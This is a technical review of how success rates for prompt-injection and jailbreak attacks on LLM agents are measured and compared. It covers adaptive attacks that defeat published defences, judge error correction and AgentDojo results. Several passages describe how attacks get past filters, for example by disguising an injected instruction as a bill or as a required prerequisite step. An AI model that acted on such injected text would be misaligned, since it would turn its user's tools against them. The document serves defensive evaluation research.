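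Automated verdicts can be even less accurate when a tool searches widely for failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6%) of the 312 failures the automated method flagged, so publishing the unreviewed count would have been badly misleading. That method isn't one of the scanners above, so its error rate doesn't transfer to them.

### Whether covering a catalogue shows security

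The best argument for checklists such as OWASP's is that teams forget things. A team that has spent months on jailbreaks may notice from the OWASP list that it has never checked whether a user can run up an enormous bill, and placing its tests in the matrix would show that they are all in the top row. A blank entry that matters to the product is good evidence of a gap in testing, though ticking off all ten entries can make a product look more secure than it is.

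A filled entry is much weaker evidence of security, because one test is enough to fill it. Suppose each of the six garak probes in the prompt injection category sends one prompt, and the tester runs each probe three times. If all 18 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeating one prompt three times provides less information than trying three different prompts. Fixed prompts also don't show what would happen if an attacker revised them after each failure.

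Some entries are also irrelevant to a given product. Garak's developers acknowledge, in the description in OECD's *garak*, that a security weakness in one context may not be a problem in another. A tool for malware analysts may legitimately produce code that a customer-service chatbot should refuse to write. If the team averages its results over a whole catalogue, easy passes on irrelevant entries can hide a failure on a relevant one.

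OWASP's advice on its top entry applies whether or not an application passes its tests. It recommends that developers assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. The team behind the help-desk assistant, for example, can check a ban on outside email addresses by calling the email tool directly, without choosing an attack from any catalogue.

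## Fixed attack sets and attacks that adapt

Garak's probes and AgentDojo's standard injection are fixed attacks, meaning that their texts are written in advance and every target gets the same ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target or its defence responds. For example, if a filter deletes an instruction from the supplier's leaflet, the attacker might rewrite the instruction to look like part of the warranty terms.

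A fixed attack set gives everyone the same test. If a help-desk assistant's attack success rate (ASR) was 12% last month and is 6% this month, different attacks can't explain the drop. But the set measures resistance only to known attacks, many of which were written for older models. An adaptive attack is a stronger test, but its result also depends on the attacker's skill, budget and feedback, so two teams could correctly measure ASRs of 10% and 60% on the same assistant.

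### What a low rate on a fixed set shows

A high ASR on a fixed set proves a weakness, because a real attacker can send the same texts. A low ASR proves much less. An attacker who can write anything can also copy the public texts, so

ASR of the best attacker ≥ ASR of the fixed set.

Sampling error aside, a result of 2% rules out only a true figure below 2%.

A low success rate on a fixed attack set suggests that people who copy these attacks unchanged will rarely succeed against this version of the target. This is useful to know because copying takes no skill. A team can also rerun the set after every update to check that old attacks haven't started working again.

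A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that a defence has any effect. In *AutoDojo*, AgentDojo's main attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would look nearly perfect. The ASR may also be low because a filter has learned the test itself, as PIGuard probably had with BIPIA.

### From 11% to 81% in AgentDojo

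CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured the difference in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection against agents. The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than the previous version had.

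Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace suite, then tested them on workspace tasks they hadn't used. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%.

The attacks also succeeded in the other three suites, so they weren't overfitted to the tasks the team had practised on. An attacker who can practise on the same model may therefore not need access to a company's product to prepare an attack on it.

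CAISI also measured ASR separately for five attacker goals. The average was 57%, but attacks meant to make the agent download and run a malicious script often succeeded, while attempts to steal files on a large scale seldom did. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. As in Gray Swan's benchmark, this is well below what the formula for repeated attempts predicts, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

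CAISI's account omits the number of red teamers and the hours they spent. The 81% shows what a capable team could do to this model, but without these figures another laboratory couldn't repeat the test on a different model and compare the results.

### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported an ASR near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks achieved an ASR above 90% against most of them.

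The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four methods. All of them repeat a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the scores to propose better ones:

- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording might help. Nasr and colleagues still consider these unreliable for language models.
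- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker LLM by rewarding it for success.
- Search has an LLM alter the most promising attacks found so far.
- Human red teaming took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

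One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's task, but this doesn't stop the attack because the agent treats the attacker's step as part of that task.

Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computation the attack would need. For each defence, they chose the attack method they expected to work best and kept the benchmark its developers had used. They warn that attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, so a defence with a rate of 95% isn't necessarily better than one with 98%.

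Their results are strong evidence against claims of near-zero risk, but don't help a company choose between two imperfect defences. *AutoDojo* adds that some of the attacks are hard to reproduce because people helped to create them, and that none of the 12 defences works by restricting what an agent can do.

### AutoDojo's six rounds

AutoDojo replaces the human attacker with an LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gives it a small budget. The LLM starts with a list of existing attacks, ranked by how many user tasks each one hijacked. In each round, it suggests why the attacks worked or failed and writes a new one, which the benchmark tests and adds to the list. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new attack. The LLM is shown the document that will contain its text and the number of successes, but not the defence or the agent's replies.

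The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on the 389 cases in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites.

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that look like injections | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | An LLM removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
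| Progent | Limits tool calls to those the user's request needs | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | Controls which data can reach which tools | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard looks safer than Progent against the fixed attacks, but less safe against AutoDojo's. In one banking case, PIGuard deleted most of the fixed attack and left the agent nothing to act on. AutoDojo's version looked like an ordinary bill with updated payment details. No sentence in it read as an instruction, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. Rewording an attack helps much less against Progent, because it doesn't change which tools the agent may call.

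With no defence, AutoDojo did slightly worse than the fixed attack. It must produce a new attack text, even when one of the attacks it started from works better. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the attack success rate would be at least 58.6%.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. Without a defence, AutoDojo's ASR was only 8.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

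### Adaptive attacks that lose to fixed ones

*AutoDojo* compares its attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs of the target. With no defence, AutoDojo's attack reached 52.4% and the best of the four reached 23.1%. With DataFilter, the figures were 33.4% and 5.7%. The fixed attack, a text that AgentDojo's developers published in 2024, reached 58.6% and 12.6% in the same two settings, so it was stronger than all four earlier adaptive attacks with this number of runs.

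The budget was smaller than these attacks normally use, which especially hurt the two that have to train an attacker model first. With their published training budgets, both did better against nearly every defence, one of them substantially, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight of the ten. The equal budget also counted only runs of the target. AutoDojo used a frontier model to write its texts, while the published versions of the two trained attackers use models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

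In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example of how much the choice of adaptive attack matters. They tested Meta-SecAlign, the training method for making models resist injections, on text tasks with one injected instruction each. The ASR was 28.9% for a combination of six fixed attacks, 5.5% for a basic adaptive attack, and 94.0% for an attacker model trained specifically against the defended model. A developer could report only the 5.5% and still truthfully claim to have tested an adaptive attack.

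Their own defence, SecOPD, had an ASR of 9.0% against an attacker trained in the same way. On AgentDojo's fixed attack, the two defences had almost identical ASRs, 4.7% for SecOPD and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign. The difference is far too large to ignore, though part of it may come from the change of benchmark.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used the search method of Nasr and colleagues on AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. The ASR was 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% for a model trained with their own method. This comparison is more useful than most because both defences were tested against the same attack with the same stated budget. But SecPO's developers ran the test themselves, and developers' own adaptive tests have a poor record. According to *AutoDojo*, researchers in 2020 broke 13 defences for image classifiers, all of which had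 already passed adaptive tests.

### Equal attempts or equal cost

Even a budget can mean different things. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present AutoPI as a way to find varied attacks. It works from a list of 132 ways to construct an injection. An attacker LLM writes one injection for each, then rewrites those that fail using another LLM's diagnosis. AutoPI can also skip the list and keep rewriting a known attack. Either way, it stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

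They compared it with two attackers that need preparation. CtH trains an attacker model against increasingly robust targets, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies. The target was Qwen3.6-35B on all of AgentDojo's suites, and each attacker had the same limit on computing power, including any used for training.

| Attacker | ASR after one attempt | Attempts allowed per case | ASR at that budget |
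|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 42.6% | 41 | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, rewriting a known attack | 10.4% | 601 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, using the whole list | 10.4% | 529 | 42.9% |

PIMiner is three times as successful as AutoPI on the first attempt, but AutoPI overtakes it when both use the same amount of computation, because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. The number of attempts is the better measure when every failure risks alerting the victim. The amount of computation is more relevant to an attacker who can practise privately on their own copy of the product.

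Differences in preparation also make the comparison uneven. PIMiner built its library on the test benchmark, AgentDojo, with the same target model. The full cost of training CtH is unknown because its developers trained the released version against paid models and didn't report what they spent, so Damianakis and Psounis had to use a low estimate.

The differences almost disappear against a stronger model. On 97 cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in four, CtH and PIMiner in five each, and AutoPI in six. The paper's abstract gives AutoPI's ASR as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but this is a difference of one or two cases. In most cases, Haiku 5.5 resisted hundreds of attempts by these attackers. However, AutoPI's attacker was a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one might do better.

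### Standardising the attacker

Testers could standardise the attacking procedure instead of the attack texts. Each target would then face different texts, but from the same attacker working under the same rules. The rules would have to fix at least four things:

- **The attacker model**, including its instructions, any training and the attacks it starts from. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models write more effective injections, while models with safety training may refuse to write them. Unless the tester records such refusals, they make the target look secure.
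- **The number of queries to the target.** Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's ASR rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve, with most of the later gain in the travel suite. Testers should report computing cost as well.
- **The feedback after each attempt.** More isn't always better for the attacker. When AutoDojo's attacker also received PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent.
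- **The stopping rule**, such as stopping at the first success or using the whole budget and keeping the best text.

AutoDojo and AutoPI both come close to this. AutoPI's attacker is better suited to a long-lived standard, because it is the same open model for every target and testers can keep a copy. Google could withdraw or change the hosted model that AutoDojo used.

The result should be a curve that shows the ASR at each budget, as AutoPI's developers publish, because a single point can favour the wrong defence. Suppose a company is considering two defences for its help-desk assistant. The first is a filter that stops most attacks but can be beaten in every case, with a 2% chance per attempt. The second restricts the email tool so that 85% of the attacker's goals become impossible, but each attempt at the other 15% succeeds half the time. If attempts are independent, the formula for repeated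 attempts gives these invented results:

| Attempts per case | ASR with the filter | ASR with the restricted tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 15.0% |

The filter does better in a test with one attempt, and the restricted tool does better in a test with 25 or more. Against an attacker who learns from failed attempts, the restricted tool would probably overtake the filter after fewer attempts, because its ASR can't rise above 15% however good the attacker gets.

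The relevant part of the curve depends on the attacker. A supplier who can change one leaflet a year and never learns the result is near the top of the table. Someone who can buy the same assistant and practise on it is near the bottom, even if the company would notice a second failed attempt on its own system.

### When the attacker model improves

As with DTap's attacker, upgrading a standard attacker can raise the attack success rate against an unchanged product. The higher rate is valid for estimating risk, since criminals can use the better model too, but readers may wrongly conclude that the product has become worse.

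As with a target that its organisers regularly replace, testers can separate a change in the product from a change in the attacker by retesting an earlier product. Suppose last year's assistant had an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% at 100 attempts, and this year's has 15% with a newer attacker. If last year's assistant scores 25% against the newer attacker, the product has improved. This test requires a working copy of the old assistant, which may be impossible to get if it used a hosted model that the provider has retired. In that case, testers can run the old attacker on the new assistant instead.

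Freezing the attacker model avoids the problem for a while. A frozen attacker ages more slowly than a fixed set of texts because it can write new attacks for each defence, but it will eventually be much weaker than real attackers. The choice of attacker model may also have only a modest effect on results. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's ASR was 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% with the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and chance could explain differences of that size. But all three models are recent, so these results are weak evidence about the next generation.

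A more serious problem is that if a standard attacker keeps using the same few tricks, developers can train against it just as they can against fixed texts. In AutoPI's tests, more than 99% of CtH's successful attacks included some claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis also cite an experiment in which developers trained a defence on attacks that mostly followed two templates, and the ASR of an unfamiliar type of attack against it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

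They propose reporting the number of techniques that succeeded at least once alongside the attack success rate (ASR). When AutoPI used its whole list, it succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques, compared with 22 for PIMiner and 21 for CtH, although CtH broke about twice as many cases.

A general attacker can also miss a technique that would have worked better than those it tried. Damianakis and Psounis quote results from Google DeepMind in which an adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to forging turns of the conversation, it broke the model in 64% of scenarios. A standard procedure should therefore give each main type of technique its own budget as well as run a general search.

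## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two tests that use the same standard attacker may still differ in their goals, their judge and the number of attempts they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared despite such differences. They conclude that published rates often don't support the claims researchers base on them, such as that one attack is stronger or one model safer.

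### Estimates and estimands

Their analogy is a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, doctors treat these figures as estimates of what would happen to patients in general. The quantity a figure estimates is called its estimand. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would not be valid, however many patients took part, because the estimands differ.

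The estimand of an ASR is the probability that an attack achieves its goal. Three things define it:

- **The success criteria**, which state exactly what behaviour counts as a success.
- **The distribution of goals**, meaning the population of attacker goals that the tested ones are supposed to represent.
- **The attacker's conditions**, such as access, resources and information.

The estimand also depends on the counting rule, which turns the results of several attempts into one verdict per goal.

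Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing their estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate) would support the claim in question. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Adding test cases reduces random error but doesn't fix a failure of either requirement.

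### 392 responses against one

Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method that varies the settings controlling how a model chooses its words. They reported an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which searches for a disruptive string of characters.

For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation produced eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response for the judge to assess. GCG improved its string over 500 steps, but the judge assessed only one response to the final version.

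Generation Exploitation's 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds (a best-of-*k* rate), while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds (a one-shot rate). If the tries are independent, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

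They also sampled 49 responses per request at each setting to check whether some settings really make the model easier to break. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

At higher temperatures, the successes were spread over more requests, so repeated attempts helped more than they would have if a few requests had accounted for all the successes. Most of the apparent effect of the settings came from combining responses that were more random with a rule that counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

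### Plain requests asked fifty times

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a request as broken if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, but their baseline was the unmodified request, sent once. The baseline attack success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% against this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But a jailbreak given 50 attempts should still have to outperform plain requests given the same number.

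An attack's own settings can create the same problem. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR jailbreak against Mistral 7B. They tried three instruction templates for PAIR's attacker LLM, each with one, two or three rounds of revision. The best of the nine settings had an ASR of 69%, while the average was 40%. Researchers who tuned their own method but ran PAIR at an average setting would make PAIR look much weaker than it is.

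Maple and colleagues also propose reporting the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. With three rounds, the three templates together broke 88% of requests. They conclude that different templates break different requests, but the evidence is weak because using three templates also means three runs per request instead of one. With a single round, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%, close to the 49% expected from three independent attempts with those success rates. To show that variety helps, they would also have to run the best template three times on each request.

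### Goals that don't represent the harm

A baseline of 31% for a cautious model is also a reason to doubt that all the requests were harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten on political activities and found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could help with a campaign task. This category had the highest reported ASR for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%.

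An attack success rate (ASR) isn't a valid measurement if the sample of goals doesn't match the population it should represent. The mismatch also undermines comparisons between types of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about crime are extreme, a higher ASR for adult content may not reflect the model's weaknesses. The comparison would make sense if both sets were random samples of what real users ask.

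### How judge errors change a rate

Let *a* be the true success probability. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For one-shot tests, real successes make up a share *a* of the responses and contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). So

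expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems. The judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each. The error rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
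| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable, although the only difference is in how the judge scores its responses. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate overall on both.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected ASR is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The low ASRs of recent models are therefore especially sensitive to a judge's false positives.

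The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reported an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. They also found that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response as compliance.

### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

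*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B.

Testers estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled, and these estimates are uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If people have labelled 100 real successes and 100 failures from system B, the 95% interval for its true attack success rate by that formula runs from about 41% to 59%, even with unlimited test cases. With the same number of labels for system A,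 the difference between the systems is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, nearly as much as the false gap that the correction removed.

Labelling only one system's responses and using its error rates for both saves money but can make the comparison less accurate. With system A's error rates, system B's corrected ASR would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, and the false gap between the two systems would grow from 14 points to 23.

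*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this effect in two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two LLM judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful, because the correction divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which were nearly equal for one model. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, identified the better model but put the gap at 13 to 15 points. Replacing a judge this poor is better than trying to correct its verdicts.

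The correction is also of little use when the judge reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that judges of agents handling customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the failures. Testers can then infer almost nothing about the true rate from a measured rate of zero, unless human labels show how much the judge misses. With such labels, they can at least set an upper limit. If the judge flags none of 100 independent cases, its expected ASR is probably below 3%, so with a TPR of 20% the true rate is probably below 15%.

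Safety judges may be less accurate than their developers' tests suggest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave to five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of these responses, four widely used judges did little better than chance. However, the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

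The researchers in that audit corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one comparison, an attack that generates many variants of a request and keeps the most promising response went from the highest ASR to the lowest after this correction. The correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses the judge had passed as safe.

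### Eight jailbreaks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, examined both the judge and the counting rule. They tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, all small open models, with the same 50 harmful requests. They used three judges:

- Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
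- A classifier, which Huang and colleagues trained for Generation Exploitation, gives each response a risk score.
- Qwen3-30B follows written instructions to assess whether the response refuses, and how specific and convincing it is.

The table shows the average ASR over the three models for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
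| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, a science-fiction frame | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. In 31 of 50 responses the researchers read, Vicuna had merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier wasn't simply stricter than the Qwen3 judge, since it gave DeepInception no successes.

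The ranking of the models changed less from judge to judge than the ranking of the attacks. With every judge, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model and Llama 2 the least, averaged over the eight methods.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, with the Qwen3 judge, rewriting had an ASR of 64% using up to 25 responses per request, in five separate chains of revisions, while DeepInception had an ASR of 32% using one. When both could use up to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

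Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, for rewriting, this change reduced both the number of responses and the number of chains. Having fewer chains may explain most of the fall. If one chain succeeds 16% of the time, five independent chains would succeed at least once 58% of the time, close to the original 64%.

The third experiment gave Llama 2 unmodified requests, with no jailbreak. The ASR was zero with all three judges when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times at a standard temperature, the ASR rose to 100% with keywords, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated 42%. In the main test, none of the eight jailbreaks, each with its original number of attempts, had exceeded 30% against Llama 2 with the Qwen3 judge, so repeating the unmodified request 100 times produced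 a higher ASR than any of them.

The classifier's 80% is nearly twice the manual estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier for their 83%, but they sampled responses at a higher temperature, which makes incoherent responses more likely. Their 83% may also be too high, although their argument for giving the baseline equal attempts doesn't depend on the exact figure.

False positives do more damage under best-of-*k* counting because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts each, if its mistakes are independent and no attempt succeeds. A tester who corrects a best-of-50 rate therefore needs the judge's error rates for the whole procedure, not for single responses.

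The researchers ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. They didn't validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and they say the code for its scores still needs checking. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion attacks and guided PAIR, so it was partly judging its own work. Even so, the difference for translation, between 144 and 4 successes out of 150, is far too large to be chance, and the translated-back requests explain much of it.

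### What an application adds to the conditions

The target in these jailbreak studies is little more than a model and its settings, but an LLM application has many more parts that can change the estimand. The table applies the framework to the help-desk assistant.

| Part of the estimand | In a jailbreak test | What the help-desk assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The response gives harmful help | An effect outside the model, such as the staff directory reaching an outsider; whether an action that a filter blocks still counts |
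| Goals | Harmful requests | Pairs of an employee's task and an attacker's goal |
| Attacker's conditions | Access to the model, attempts, feedback | Which document he can edit, what he knows of the employee's question, whether he ever learns the result |
| Target | Model version, system prompt, temperature | Document store and search, tools, permissions, filters, human approval, limits on session length |
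| Counting rule | Single response or best of *k* | Whether a try is one question, one session or one planted document; how to count runs in which the search never returns the document |

The item in the last row can greatly affect a result. As with the doctored leaflet, a rate over all runs measures the whole assistant, while a rate over only the runs where the search returned the document measures what happens after retrieval.

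Which parts of two tests have to match depends on the claim. A claim that one model is safer than another requires the same search, tools, permissions and filters for both. A buyer choosing between two finished products wants those parts to differ, since she would be paying for them, but the goals and the attacker's conditions have to match. If one product can't send email, its attack success rate for stealing the directory by email really is zero, but this doesn't show that its model resists injections.

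Matching the conditions can require different attack texts. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, testing for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different procedures for English and French. Likewise, an attacker may reach one assistant through a leaflet and another through an email, so the tester has to write a suitable text for each. Identical procedures can also give incomparable results, for example if one developer trained its model on the test.

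### Checking the final state

Many application tests can measure success without judging text. The program that checks the dummy mailbox, for example, doesn't count an attack as successful when the model translates the instruction, writes nonsense or merely claims to have sent the file. The model's writing style doesn't affect the result either, which removes one common reason why a judge's error rates differ between models. If the check never reports a theft that didn't happen, making 50 attempts instead of one adds no false successes.

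The check is still a judge, and it can differ from the success criteria. Suppose an attack succeeds when the directory's contents reach an outsider, but the program looks only for the attached file. If the assistant attaches the file in nine thefts and pastes the names into the email in three, the program detects nine of the 12, a TPR of 75%. For a model that always pastes the names, it would detect no thefts at all. The tester can reduce these misses by planting a few invented employees in the directory and searching all outgoing messages for their names, although the search could still miss encoded text.

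A program can also count an outcome that the attack didn't cause, such as an assistant sending the directory to a wrong address by mistake. Running the same tasks without an attack shows how often this happens.

Inspecting the final state does not correct for unequal numbers of attempts or unrepresentative goals. When the harm is the text of the response itself, the tester also needs a labelled sample of responses from each application she compares.

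### Unequal tests and searches

Some unequal tests still support a conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues formally present the two requirements as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and treating them as necessary would rule out most comparisons between published rates. Suppose one assistant has an ASR of 5% after 100 attempts per goal and another has 20% after one attempt, with everything else the same. Extra attempts can't lower a best-of-*k* rate, so the first assistant would have at most 5% after one attempt and the second at least 20% after 100. Sampling error aside, the first is safer at both numbers of attempts. This reasoning doesn't work for Generation Exploitation and GCG, because the method with more attempts also had the higher rate.

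The requirements also don't apply to searches for a weakness, which Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their argument. A tester who finds one way to steal the directory only has to confirm that the theft was real, and she can check a single case by hand. Generating the 392 responses per request was likewise a good way to search for requests that Llama 2 would sometimes answer, as long as somebody checked the responses that the classifier had accepted.

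## How results change when the target changes

Two AgentDojo results may come from different versions of the test, though researchers often compare them as if the test were the same. One team may have moved the attack to a different part of the agent's input, repaired a faulty scoring rule or run a different selection of cases. Such changes to the target can shift the attack success rate (ASR) by more than the difference between two models.

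### The same text in a tool's output and in its description

An agent reads a tool's description before deciding whether to call the tool, and reads its output after the call. AgentDojo's own attacks appear in the output. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gave each agent an attacker-controlled tool and added identical hostile text to either the tool's output or its description. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the success check stayed the same.

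The researchers ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites. The table shows six of the models, with each ASR averaged over the suites.

| Model | ASR, text in the output | ASR, text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

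Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the text moved between outputs and descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking on outputs barely predicted the ranking on descriptions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.10, compared with the 0.28 that Liu found for injection detectors on two agent benchmarks.

Some of the 35 reversals mean little. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small both had an ASR of about 32% on outputs, so chance decided which ranked higher there. The researchers also ran five of the models on 403 cases and the other eight on only 175. This doesn't affect the comparison between surfaces, because they ran each model on the same cases for both, but it makes comparisons between models from different groups less exact.

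Testing outputs alone usually gave an ASR close to the worst case, but sometimes one far below it. For each model and suite, the researchers took the higher of the two ASRs and subtracted the ASR on outputs. The mean difference was 9.1 percentage points and the median across models was 1.4. Without Gemini 3 Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4), the mean falls to 2.1. Even 2.1 is probably a little too high, because random error tends to inflate the higher of two measured rates.

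Those two models also looked safest when the test measured outputs. They were the only ones with an attack success rate below 10% on that test, so a company that used it to choose a model would have picked one of the two with the largest hidden weakness.

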